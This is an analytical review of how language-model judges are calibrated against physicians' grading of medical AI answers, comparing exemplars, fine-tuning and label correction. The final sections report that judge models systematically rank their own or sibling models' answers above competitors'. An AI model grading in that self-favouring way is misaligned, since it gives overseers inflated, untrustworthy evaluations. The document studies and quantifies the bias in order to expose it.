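The researchers compared ten versions of the matching judge. Three of the researchers labelled 450 training items and 50 test items, consulting two clinicians when they were unsure. The figures below therefore measure agreement with the researchers' labels.

| Judge | Method | Overall agreement | Items with no match | Matches copied exactly | Matches at least partly found |
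| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Zero-shot | 74% | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zero-shot | 17% | 11% | 32% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5-shot | 71% | 93% | 14% | 14% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5-shot | 63% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Fine-tuned | 76% | 97% | 21% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Fine-tuned | 80% | 94% | 43% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Fine-tuned | 85% | 100% | 46% | 57% |
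| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 87% | 97% | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuned | 89% | 97% | 68% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuned | 96% | 100% | 84% | 92% |

These rates imply that about 72% of the test items had no match, so always answering "no match" would do roughly as well as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did without fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned judge did clearly better, getting 96% of 50 items right. But the 95% interval for that score runs from about 87% to 99%, and only about 14 of the items had a match to find.

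The labelled items also came from narrow sources. One small model, Aloe-8B, wrote all the drafts, and the clinicians' sentences came from replies to at most 100 messages. The paper doesn't describe any step to prevent sentences about the same message from appearing in both the training and test sets. The researchers then used the judge on drafts by other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may express the same content in ways not found in the labelled items.

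Three clinicians in the study replied to the same 40 messages, and the researchers treated each clinician's reply as a draft for the others. The average edit-F1 was 0.24, which the paper interprets as saving only 24% of the editing. The best AI drafts, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 on a larger set of messages that included these 40. By this measure, an experienced colleague's reply needs about as much editing as the AI's. Most of the expected edits must therefore reflect differences between clinicians, since three quarters of a colleague's reply is unlikely to be wrong. The clinicians agreed much more on what kinds of content to include, such as empathy or questions about symptoms, with a score of 0.62.

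A clinician who edits a draft may leave faults in place, while estimating edits by comparing the draft with an independently written reply counts harmless differences as faults. A developer could reduce both problems by showing each estimated edit to a second clinician and asking whether the draft would be unacceptable without it.

### Correcting the labels

Physicians can also edit the reference labels. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) did this for MedCalc-Bench, which tests how well models calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from written case notes. The benchmark's creators had used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and then calculated the score with scripts, so errors in either step could end up in the labels.

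The team first asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to audit the 1,047 test labels, and it flagged 26.6% as likely errors. A physician checked seven of these and agreed with the audit on all seven. The team then had the same model recalculate every score five times without seeing the original label, and kept the result if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. In total, 27.3% of the original labels appeared to be wrong or to be for scores that could not be calculated from the note.

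Physicians then calculated scores for 50 of the cases where the original and recalculated labels differed most. One physician scored each case without seeing either label, to limit the influence of an existing answer. The physicians agreed with the recalculated label in 37 cases (74%, interval 60% to 84%) and with the original in ten (20%, interval 11% to 33%).

These percentages apply only to the most disputed cases, so they don't mean that 80% of the benchmark was wrong. Where the two sets of labels conflict, the recalculated ones are much better, but they still failed to match the physician in about a quarter of these cases. Some of those mismatches could be the physician's error, since nobody repeated the calculation.

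The researchers also used the physicians' answers to correct labels that no physician had reviewed. When a physician disagreed with a recalculated label, the researchers read the model's reasoning. If the model had misapplied a scoring rule, they revised the labels of other cases that used the same rule. Without knowing the reason for a disagreement, they could have corrected only the label the physician had reviewed.

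Label errors had a large effect on both testing and training. Leading models' measured accuracy was 16 to 23 percentage points lower with the original labels than with the corrected ones. Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B. On the 50 cases scored by physicians, the copy trained on the recalculated labels reached 51.9% accuracy, and the copy trained on the original labels reached 38.4%. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary cases, because the team had picked these 50 for their conflicting labels. The trained models calculated scores and did not grade answers, but a judge fine-tuned on faulty labels would face the same problem.

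Reviewing only the labels in a calibration set that conflict with the judge's verdicts saves physicians' time, but it misses errors that the judge and the labels share, and can overstate the judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge agrees with the labels on 80 of 100 answers. Physicians review the other 20 and change ten labels to match the judge. Its agreement rises to 90%, although the judge hasn't changed. Some of the 80 matching labels may also be wrong, and correcting them would lower the figure, but nobody has reviewed them. Also reviewing a random sample of the matching cases, with the judge's verdict hidden, would show how large this effect is.

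## Do in-context exemplars bring a judge closer to physicians, or does that take fine-tuning?

Putting a few physician-graded answers into a judge's prompt has not reliably improved its agreement with physicians. Some judges improved slightly, while others stayed the same or got clearly worse. Fine-tuning on physicians' scores has worked better, especially with small models, although the best results come from very few patient cases. The comparison is also uneven, because the fine-tuned judges typically learned from dozens or hundreds of graded answers, while the prompts held no more than five.

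### How exemplars work

A language model bases each word it produces on everything in its prompt, so graded answers placed there influence its verdict. The examples don't change the model's weights, so their effect ends when the developer removes them.

Suppose a judge has to decide whether "ask a pharmacist about your other medicines" counts as a bleeding warning for the woman on warfarin. The rubric doesn't cover this, but the prompt includes an answer to another patient on a blood thinner that ended with similar advice, and physicians gave it a 1 for safety. The judge can use that score as a precedent. With enough precedents, it could apply the panel's threshold even if nobody had put that threshold into words. Methods that search for better instructions, such as GEPA, have to put it into words. Exemplars also work with commercial models whose weights are not available, and developers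 can reuse them when a new model comes out. *CLR-voyance* gives this as one reason for preferring them to fine-tuning.

### Choosing the exemplars

Developers first have to decide how many exemplars to use. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found exemplars in 12 of their 49 studies, with one to 12 per prompt. A single exemplar shows the judge an example of one score but not where the other scores begin.

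The exemplars should also cover the range of scores, which a random draw often fails to do. If one answer in ten is bad, five randomly chosen exemplars will include no bad answer 59% of the time, leaving the judge with only examples that physicians approve of. The mix and order of labels can matter too, because language models sometimes favour the label that appears most often or most recently in the prompt. Five exemplars can be arranged in 120 ways, and few developers test more than one.

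Exemplars can also include the physician's reasons for a score. A sentence of explanation can identify a problem, such as a missing warning, that a score of 1 alone does not. But physicians seldom write explanations. In *CLR-voyance*, they wrote 387 comments for about 2,500 verdicts, and one of the four physicians wrote 71% of the comments, so exemplars with reasons would mostly have taught the judge that physician's view.

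With so few examples, a judge can also pick up features that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose two of five exemplars have low scores and three have high ones. If an irrelevant feature, such as a greeting or a bulleted list, appears at random in half of all answers, there is a 1 in 16 chance that it will perfectly separate the high scores from the low ones. With 20 independent features like this, the chance that at least one does so is about 72%. The judge can't tell from the exemplars alone whether the physicians were responding to that feature or to something else.

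Long patient records make this harder. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had judges grade summaries of several hospital or clinic visits. Without exemplars, a typical prompt was already 9,000 to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from the patient's notes. Five exemplars raised the cost of one GPT-4o evaluation from 3 cents to 10, which suggests they took up more of the prompt than the case being graded. Models can overlook details in the middle of a long input, and a score may depend on one line in the notes. Leaving the notes out of the exemplars saves space, but then the judge can't see why physicians considered a summary inaccurate.

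### A case where exemplars helped

The clearest gain comes from a study described in a review by Genovese and colleagues. A GPT-4o judge graded answers to 94 medical questions from 0 to 3 on each of six aspects, such as accuracy and completeness. Its mean absolute error was 1.20 with the initial prompt, 0.94 with expert-graded examples and 0.62 with written scoring guidelines. The study seems to be Krolik and colleagues (2024), which *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) also cites as a success for exemplars and guidelines.

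An initial error of 1.20 on a four-point scale is very large, so almost any information about the reviewer's standard would probably have helped. The judge was compared with only one reviewer, and the developers refined the prompt over several rounds. The review doesn't mention a separate test set, so the gain may be smaller on new questions. The guidelines also improved the judge more than the examples had. In another study in the review, on judging online psychotherapy sessions, detailed guidelines raised the average correlation with human ratings by about 24%. If a panel can put its standard into words, written guidelines may work better than examples.

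### Five exemplars in CLR-voyance

The *CLR-voyance* team tested exemplars on two open models, Qwen3-32B and MedGemma-27B, using physicians' verdicts on individual rubric criteria.

| Judge | Exemplars | Agreement, all cases | κ, all cases | κ, spine cases | κ, obesity cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 76.7% | 0.419 | 0.439 | 0.402 |
| Qwen3-32B | five | 76.7% | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.400 |
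| MedGemma-27B | none | 77.3% | 0.421 | 0.431 | 0.414 |
| MedGemma-27B | five | 77.7% | 0.399 | 0.431 | 0.372 |

Exemplars made almost no difference to Qwen. MedGemma agreed with physicians on about ten more verdicts out of nearly 2,500, but its κ fell. This can happen when a judge gives the more common verdict more often, since that raises the agreement expected by chance. Giving both models five exemplars for choosing the better of two answers also produced no robust improvement.

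The paper cites Landis and Koch in calling a κ of 0.42 "substantial" agreement, but on their scale 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and "substantial" starts at 0.61. The physicians' κ with one another was 0.70, so the judges had plenty of room to improve.

The researchers explain the result by saying that they had too few cases, about 100 per group of physicians, to steer models of this size, and that the surgeons and family physicians differed from each other by more than the exemplars could convey. The first explanation is incomplete, because the prompt held five exemplars however many cases there were to choose from. A larger pool would have allowed a better choice of five, but it would not have given the judge more to learn from unless the team had also put more exemplars in the prompt.

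The second explanation is plausible for exemplars that mix both groups. However, the number of graded verdicts drops by five or six in each group when exemplars are added, which suggests that each group had its own five exemplars, each a single verdict. (Removing a whole case would have removed about 11.) If so, the judge saw verdicts from the right physicians, but five yes-or-no verdicts convey little about how those physicians apply rubrics that differ from case to case and cover everything from drug choice to tone. Without exemplars, Qwen's κ was 0.53 on criteria about accuracy and only 0.24 on criteria about communication, where personal taste matters more and exemplars had the most room to help.

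### Five exemplars in GRAND-ROUNDS

Buckley and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B five physician-scored responses from the training cases of each GRAND-ROUNDS task. Its agreement with physicians rose on some tasks and stayed the same or fell on others. On the consultation notes in NEJM Healer, agreement fell from 76% to 67%, a difference of about 22 of the 248 notes.

The study doesn't explain the fall. Physicians gave these notes 86% of the available points on average, so five exemplars would include few poor notes unless the researchers had deliberately chosen some. The rubric also adds up four separate parts, and an exemplar's total score doesn't show which part lost points. The confidence intervals don't account for the choice of exemplars, so a different five might have given a quite different result.

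### Clinical summaries: one judge improved and three got worse

Croxford and colleagues tested exemplars on a wider range of models. Seven physicians had scored 200 AI-written summaries on nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, mostly on five-point scales. The summaries covered three to five earlier visits and were meant for a clinician about to see the patient. The researchers used 160 for development and 40 for testing. Each judge received the notes, the summary, the clinician's specialty and the same rubric as the physicians. It graded every summary seven times, and the researchers compared its median score with the physicians' median.

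They drew exemplars at random from the development set, tried one, three and five, and kept the number that worked best for each model. The table shows the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and near 0 if they are unrelated.

| Judge | ICC without exemplars | ICC with exemplars | Exemplars used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 0.803 | 0.818 | 5 |
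| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.698 | 5 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.733 | 0.698 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.004 | 1 |

The study's main result is o3-mini's ICC of 0.818 with exemplars, but the model scored 0.803 without them, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The drops in ICC for GPT-4o and Mixtral could also be due to chance. On another measure of agreement, Gwet's AC2, GPT-4o improved with exemplars, from 0.771 to 0.809.

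Llama's decline with one exemplar is too large to dismiss. Its typical score was three points below the physicians' on what was mostly a five-point scale. It may have copied the score from a low-scoring example or failed to follow the task in a longer prompt. Both would be more likely in a small model like this one, which also ran at reduced numerical precision.

The ICC overstates how closely the judge agreed with the physicians, because the version used here measures the reliability of the average of their two sets of scores. The agreement between the two sets is R / (2 − R), where R is the ICC of the average, so 0.818 becomes 0.69. Krippendorff's α, a chance-corrected measure that the study also reports, was 0.677. This version of the ICC also ignores a constant gap between the two sets. Mixtral typically scored a point too high, and without exemplars its α was 0.429, compared with 0.574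 for GPT-4o, although their ICCs were almost the same.

The confidence interval for the best judge, 0.772 to 0.854, is about as wide as expected from 300 independent scores. The test set had only 40 summaries, so the calculation apparently pooled the scores for different attributes. Pooling can raise the ICC because summaries usually score lower on some attributes than on others. A judge whose scores follow that pattern can get a higher ICC even if they don't separate good summaries from bad ones.

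### How low-rank fine-tuning works

A model with 32 billion weights could simply memorise 93 graded answers, so developers who fine-tune one usually restrict how much it can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + s·B·A

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, and training changes only A and B. Suppose W is 5,000 by 5,000, so it has 25 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 5,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 5,000. Together they have 160,000 weights, or 0.64% as many as W. The pair is called an adapter. Because it is small and separate, a hospital can keep one base model and switch adapters for different rubrics or panels.

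Buckley and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 16 to turn Qwen3-32B into PrecepTron. The recipe was as follows:

1. They split each task by patient case. Tasks with ten or more cases used 20% of them for training. The Landmark and Grey Matters tasks, with six and five cases, used two each. In total, each task had between two and 46 training cases.
2. They repeated responses in the rarer score ranges, the oversampling step described earlier.
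3. They gave the model the same prompt it would receive as a judge and trained it to return the physicians' reconciled score. If physicians had not reconciled their scores, the researchers picked one of them at random.
4. They ran through the training data three times, on a single graphics processor. Each rubric got its own adapter, so the two tasks on the Bond scale shared one.

### What PrecepTron gained

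The table shows agreement rates on the test cases, with weighted κ in brackets.

| Task | Qwen3-32B before | PrecepTron | Best untuned proprietary model | Physicians with one another |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEJM CPCs | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 87% (0.65) | 92% (0.68) |
| Landmark | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 68% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Grey Matters | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 84% (0.88) | 95% (0.90) |
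| NEJM Healer | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 82% (0.81) | 77% (0.83) |
| BIDMC ER | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 91% (0.77) | 88% (0.66) |

Fine-tuning raised agreement with physicians on every task, by 4 to 15 points. Neither five exemplars nor GEPA raised it on every task. PrecepTron is clearly ahead of the best proprietary model only on the NEJM CPCs, but the best proprietary model differs from task to task, and a developer can't know which one it is without physician labels. PrecepTron can also run inside a hospital, so patient records don't have to leave it.

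The emergency cases are an exception to this improvement. Agreement rose from 87% to 91%, but κ fell from 0.68 to 0.60. This can happen because agreement counts any score within one point of the physicians', while weighted κ penalises a four-point error 16 times as heavily as a one-point error. PrecepTron may have made fewer two-point errors and more four-point errors, or used a narrower range of scores. The shared adapter may also have contributed. It learned from both the CPCs and the emergency cases, which had lower scores on average, so it may have learned a standard between the two.

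Agreement also varied by chance when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning three times with different random seeds. On NEJM Healer, κ averaged 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the released model's 0.80 was a lucky run. On the emergency cases κ averaged 0.63, so the average drop from NEJM Healer was somewhat smaller than the released model's.

In the same repeated runs, κ on NEJM Healer fell to 0.51 without oversampling, but on the other four tasks it changed by no more than 0.02. Agreement on the Landmark cases was higher without oversampling (64% against 60%). Repeating rare scores seems to protect against a drift towards the common ones, but it may slightly reduce agreement where no such drift would occur.

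### How solid is the Landmark result?

The rise from 46% to 61% on the Landmark cases is the study's most striking result, because the training set had 93 responses to only two cases. The 185 test responses came from just four cases, and the study's confidence intervals again treat them as independent.

If the judge's errors within a case are correlated at 0.2, the illustrative value used earlier, 185 responses to four cases carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval for PrecepTron's agreement rate would then run from about 39% to 79%. The improvement is more certain, since the model graded the same responses before and after training. But it amounts to only 28 responses, and a single test case could account for all of them, since each case supplied about 46 if the responses were evenly divided. The result shows that 93 labels can be enough to improve a judge, but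 not how often they would be enough.

AI-written responses tended to score well on this task, so the judge could have learned to reward an AI's writing style. To check, the researchers retrained the adapter on human-written responses alone and found no sign that the original had relied on style.

The researchers who trained PrecepTron did not check whether a score correction would have done as well. Much of the untuned judges' trouble on this task was that they scored too strictly, and a correction fitted to the same 93 scores would have fixed some of that with almost no extra work. The rise in weighted κ from 0.62 to 0.80 doesn't rule this out, because weighted κ also improves when a judge stops scoring too low. Rank correlations before and after training would show whether PrecepTron had become better at telling good reasoning from bad.

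### Does fine-tuning work elsewhere?

Croxford and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on the physicians' scores for the 160 development summaries, repeating some physicians' evaluations so that all seven physicians had equal weight. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one output over another, to try to make the judge less lenient. The preferred output was the physicians' median scores, and the other was the same scores, each raised by one point.

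Llama 3.1 8B's ICC rose from 0.332 to 0.356 after the first training stage and 0.560 after the second. Mixtral, a much larger model, barely improved, from 0.733 to 0.740 and then 0.746, and its scores were still typically a point too high. One Mixtral training run took 24 hours for the first stage and 60 for the second. Both models stayed below o3-mini, which had reached 0.803 without any training.

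For the patient-message judge described earlier, which learned from researchers' labels, fine-tuning also helped a small model far more than five exemplars did. The March 2026 version of *ClinConsensus* gives less support for fine-tuning. Its developers fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on about 33,700 rubric verdicts from HealthBench. Two physicians had agreed on some of these verdicts, and others came from an LLM judge. On physician-graded answers to Chinese medical cases, the fine-tuned judge had a macro-F1 of 0.765, compared with 0.815 for an untuned GPT-4.1 and 0.775 for GPT-5.1.

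Its training set was more than 300 times the size of PrecepTron's for the Landmark cases, but the labels did not come from the physicians whose verdicts it had to match, and the cases and criteria also differed. PrecepTron was tested on the same panel and rubric it learned from. A few dozen labels from the panel a judge has to match may therefore help more than thousands from another panel, although the two studies differ in too many ways to prove this.

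*CLR-voyance* decided against fine-tuning its judge, arguing that about 100 cases per group were too few and that training could build one group's stylistic preferences into the weights. PrecepTron's results weaken the argument about numbers. The concern about style is harder to dismiss because one surgeon who liked long lists had made most of the edits. An adapter trained on that surgeon's verdicts would probably reward long lists. Exemplars carry the same bias, but a reader can see it in the prompt and delete it.

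### MedVAL: fine-tuning without physician labels

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) presents MedVAL, a method designed to train judges without labels from physicians, who are scarce. It teaches a judge to spot factual errors by planting errors in medical text. Physicians helped define four levels of risk, from harmless to dangerous, but did not grade any of the training examples.

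GPT-4o wrote a clean and a corrupted version of each output, such as a summary of an X-ray report. The instructions set the severity of the planted errors, δ, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. GPT-4o then rated both versions, and the researchers kept the pair only if the ratings were close to what they had asked for. They measured this with

M = 1 − [c² + (e − δ)² + (e − c − δ)²] / 6

Here c is the rating of the clean version and e the rating of the corrupted one. A perfect pair has c = 0 and e = δ, which gives M = 1. Suppose the instructions specified a severity of 2/3, and GPT-4o rated the clean version 0 and the corrupted one 1/3. M is then 0.96, which is above the 0.9 threshold, so the pair stays in the training set. If GPT-4o had rated both versions 1/3, M would be 0.89 and the filter would remove the pair. The filter thus tolerates a rating that is one level off. It removes every pair in which GPT-4o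 rated both versions the same if the planted errors were meant to be moderate or severe (δ of 2/3 or 1), but it can keep such a pair if they were meant to be mild.

The researchers fine-tuned five models on the remaining pairs and tested them on 840 outputs that twelve physicians had graded for risk. The outputs came from six tasks, three of which were not used in training. The table gives the macro-F1 for the four risk levels, then the results when the levels are reduced to safe and unsafe.

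| Judge | Macro-F1, four risk levels | Unsafe outputs caught | Safe outputs passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.128 → 0.429 | 9% → 92% | 96% → 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.259 → 0.465 | 67% → 79% | 65% → 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.428 → 0.527 | 86% → 84% | 64% → 75% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.474 → 0.540 | 78% → 85% | 81% → 83% |
| GPT-4o | 0.545 → 0.587 | 84% → 79% | 86% → 91% |

All five models improved on the four risk levels, and the weakest improved most. Aali and colleagues report that average F1 on the safe/unsafe decision rose from 66% to 83%. Most of this gain came from Llama-3.2-3B, which had flagged almost nothing as unsafe before training. Without it, the average rises from 79% to 83%. GPT-4o became better at recognising safe outputs but missed about one in five unsafe ones instead of one in six, a small step backwards for a judge meant to protect patients.

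Most of the gain for small models came from imitating GPT-4o. When Llama-3.2-3B learned from its own filtered examples, its macro-F1 reached only 0.221. The test also resembled the training, because the researchers planted errors in the test outputs using the same instructions as in training. The test included some natural errors, but the results may not carry over to text with only natural errors.

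MedVAL works without physician labels partly because it judges something fairly objective. Whether a summary contradicts its source report depends little on who is reading, and physicians who graded the same outputs agreed closely (α = 0.848). Agreement was much lower (0.560) on condensing patients' messages into a single question, and the judges also did poorly on that task. A judge still needs a particular panel's own labels to learn how much detail that panel expects or whether it would accept "ask a pharmacist" as a warning, because synthetic errors can't teach those preferences.

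### Would more or better exemplars close the gap?

None of these studies put as many examples in a judge's prompt as were used for fine-tuning. On the Landmark cases, PrecepTron was fine-tuned on 93 scored responses, while the prompted version of the same model was given five. The difference in results could come from changing the weights or from the 88 extra examples. If each response takes 1,000 tokens, all 93 would fit in a prompt of about 100,000 tokens, which is within the 128,000-token limit of GPT-4o, the model Croxford and colleagues used. Long prompts can cause other problems, but a test with five, 20 and 93 exemplars would show whether agreement with physicians keeps rising as exemplars are added.

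Retrieved exemplars are also untested here. A program would search the calibration set for the graded answers most similar to the one under review, instead of using the same five every time. For the woman on warfarin, it might find answers about other patients on blood thinners, which would be more useful than five random cases. But the judge might copy the score of a similar answer that gives the opposite advice, since an answer that recommends ibuprofen can share most of its words with one that warns against it.

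The strongest judge given exemplars in these tests was o3-mini, released in January 2025. Buckley and colleagues tried exemplars only on Qwen3-32B, and the *CLR-voyance* team only on its two open models, though both studies also used GPT-5 as a judge. Stronger reasoning models may make better use of exemplars, since o3-mini improved slightly while GPT-4o and the smaller models mostly got worse. But one small, statistically uncertain gain is very little evidence, and the best untuned judges now available have not yet been tested with exemplars.

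## Which biases remain because the judge is itself a language model?

A judge that matches physicians on average can still favour its own answers or those of its model family, a bias called self-preference. In medicine, one study found this bias in all eight judges it tested, while two others found no clear sign of it. Judges also tend to reward long answers, and the order of the answers influences some judges. Tuning doesn't necessarily remove these biases. For instance, a correction based only on the judge's score adjusts a 4 the same way whether the judge gave it to its own answer or to a competitor's.

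### Eight models grade one another

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 questions that practising physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, including its own. The judge saw the answers side by side, in random order and without the names of the models that wrote them. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked them from first to eighth.

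The main measure was rank bias:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

A positive value means that a model ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do. Score bias is the same comparison using average criterion scores. The win rate is how often a judge ranks its own answer above a competitor's. Unlike the two bias measures, the win rate also rises when a model writes better answers.

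| Judge | Rank bias | Score bias | Win rate | Rank bias in conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% | +0.89 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% | +0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% | +0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% | +0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% | +0.76 |
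| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% | +0.29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% | +0.22 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol imply that it gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them 4.7. The win rate alone would be a misleading measure of this bias because it also depends on the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also put them near the top. Qwen3.8-27B doesn't appear to favor itself by win rate because its answers were the weakest, but it still ranked them slightly higher than the other judges did.

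Score bias has a different flaw, because it mixes self-preference with strictness. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, presumably because it scores every answer strictly, but it still ranked them above nearly all competitors. Averaging over all eight judges cancels these differences in strictness and leaves a score bias of about 0.17 points on the five-point scale.

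The five criteria don't seem to cause the bias. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria, the average rank bias was 1.26. The bias also didn't clearly vary with medical specialty.

In the conversations, each model played the clinician in 200 scenarios based on published teaching cases, while a Mistral model played the patient. The judges read the first two, four, six or eight turns. Average rank bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places, about half as large as for single answers, and showed no clear trend with conversation length.

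The study appeared before physicians had finished reviewing the answers, so the results show that judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not whether they rank them higher than physicians would. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's high rankings of its own answers may be right if they reflect something physicians value that the other models' rankings leave out.

### Why did two other studies find no self-preference?

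Buckley and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 answer and grade four of the GRAND-ROUNDS tasks, and found no systematic self-preference. In Rouillard and colleagues' three-model jury, members scored diagnoses from their own provider at most 0.041 points higher on average on a 5-point scale (1 to 5), and the confidence intervals included zero.

One likely reason for the conflict is that both studies compared rubric scores, whereas Ansari and colleagues' main result comes from rankings, which magnify small differences between answers of similar quality. Five of the eight models in their study had average scores within 0.25 points of one another, so a judge among those five that added 0.3 points to its own answer could lift it past the other four. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures roughly fit this pattern.

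Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared grading formats directly on a test of following instructions, where software can check the right verdict. Self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they scored answers or checked them against yes-or-no criteria. However, even objective criteria didn't eliminate it. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass a failed test when the code was its own as when an unrelated model had written it. (GPT-5 got 97% of these verdicts right, so the ratio compares two small error rates.)

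Pombal and colleagues also tested 12 judges on HealthBench, using the majority vote of five models as the reference because physicians had not graded these answers. Six judges were more likely to wrongly mark a criterion as met when the answer was their own, four were less likely, and two showed no clear difference. GPT-5 had the strongest bias. It was 54% more likely to wrongly mark a criterion as met for its own answers, and it overestimated its own HealthBench score by about four points. The largest distortion of any model's score was about ten points, enough to change the order of leading models. Criteria on communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable to this bias than those on accuracy, and criteria that deduct points were also more vulnerable.

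The two studies that found no self-preference also had features that could reduce or hide it. The jury had the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning as a reference, and a diagnosis leaves less room for a recognisable style than a long answer does. Its statistical model, as described, didn't adjust for the quality of the models that wrote the diagnoses, so unusually good or bad models from one provider could mask a preference or look like one. The test by Buckley and colleagues compared average scores, and one of its four tasks had only six cases, so it could easily have missed a bias of 0.17 points.

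### Recognition, shared taste or better answers?

Answer quality can't explain the rank bias, because all the judges ranked the same answer. A judge could favour its own answer either because it identifies the text as its own or because it applies the same preferences when writing and judging. For example, a model that favours detailed citations will tend to include them when writing and reward them when judging.

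Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking for 200 questions with each answer's author named. Average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Judges therefore favour their own answers even without labels, but they may still be recognising them. A label adds no information if a judge already recognises its own style, and a judge shown its own name may compensate for the bias. Swapping the labels would be a better test, since the bias would follow the name if recognition caused it and the text if the writing itself did.

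Earlier research supports two explanations for why judges prefer their own text. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) linked this preference to a model's ability to identify its own text. Wataoka and colleagues (2025) found that judges overrate text that is predictable to them. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, whether or not the model recognises it.

The results for model families suggest shared taste. Judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. But those rankings make up only half of the average, which would be around 0.6 if judges had no preference for their sibling's answers. A value of 1.27 implies that a judge favours its sibling's answers by more than one place, nearly as much as its own. Recognition could still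 contribute if siblings have a similar style.

### GPT-5 as a judge in CLR-voyance

*CLR-voyance* compares judges with physicians directly. In its blind comparisons, the surgeons and family physicians chose between answers from CLR-voyance-8B, a small model the team had trained, and answers from GPT-5, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B or Qwen3-8B. Five untuned judges then chose between the same answers, and the researchers compared their choices with the physicians' in cases where both physicians in a group had agreed. The last column covers only the spine cases comparing CLR-voyance-8B with GPT-5.

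| Judge | Agreement, spine (κ) | Agreement, obesity (κ) | Agreement, spine, GPT-5 comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.4% (−0.03) | 85.0% (0.53) | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.9% (0.05) | 85.7% (0.64) | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% (0.04) | 84.2% (0.62) | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.4% (0.03) | 78.2% (0.51) | 13.6% |
| GPT-5 | 43.2% (0.02) | 69.2% (0.40) | 0.0% |

GPT-5 agreed least with the physicians in both groups. The paper reports that GPT-5 always preferred its own answer to CLR-voyance-8B's and attributes this to self-preference. The surgeons' shared choice on the spine cases was always CLR-voyance-8B, so GPT-5 disagreed with them every time.

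Self-preference explains only part of this. Qwen3-32B also preferred GPT-5's answer in about nine out of ten of these comparisons, even though CLR-voyance-8B was built on a Qwen model. The percentages are consistent with 22 comparisons, in which Qwen3-32B agreed with the surgeons twice and MedGemma-27B nine times. If either model chooses as an outside judge would, self-preference accounts for between two and nine of GPT-5's 22 disagreements. The rest reflect different preferences between the surgeons and language models in general, or a real weakness in CLR-voyance-8B's answers that the surgeons didn't mind.

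GPT-5 also agreed least with the surgeons when its own answers were not in the comparison. On obesity cases, it matched Qwen3-32B at 72% agreement on comparisons that included GPT-5's answers. Its low overall agreement came mostly from comparisons between CLR-voyance-8B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, where it agreed with the physicians 67% of the time, while the other judges did so 83% to 100% of the time.

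MedGemma-27B reached 78.4% agreement on the spine cases but a κ of −0.03. These figures are compatible because the surgeons' shared choice was CLR-voyance-8B in 78 of 79 comparisons, and κ means little in a set this one-sided. A rule that always picked CLR-voyance-8B would have reached 99% agreement, and MedGemma-27B did better than the other judges because it picked that model more often.

### One model behind the rubric, the grades and the reward

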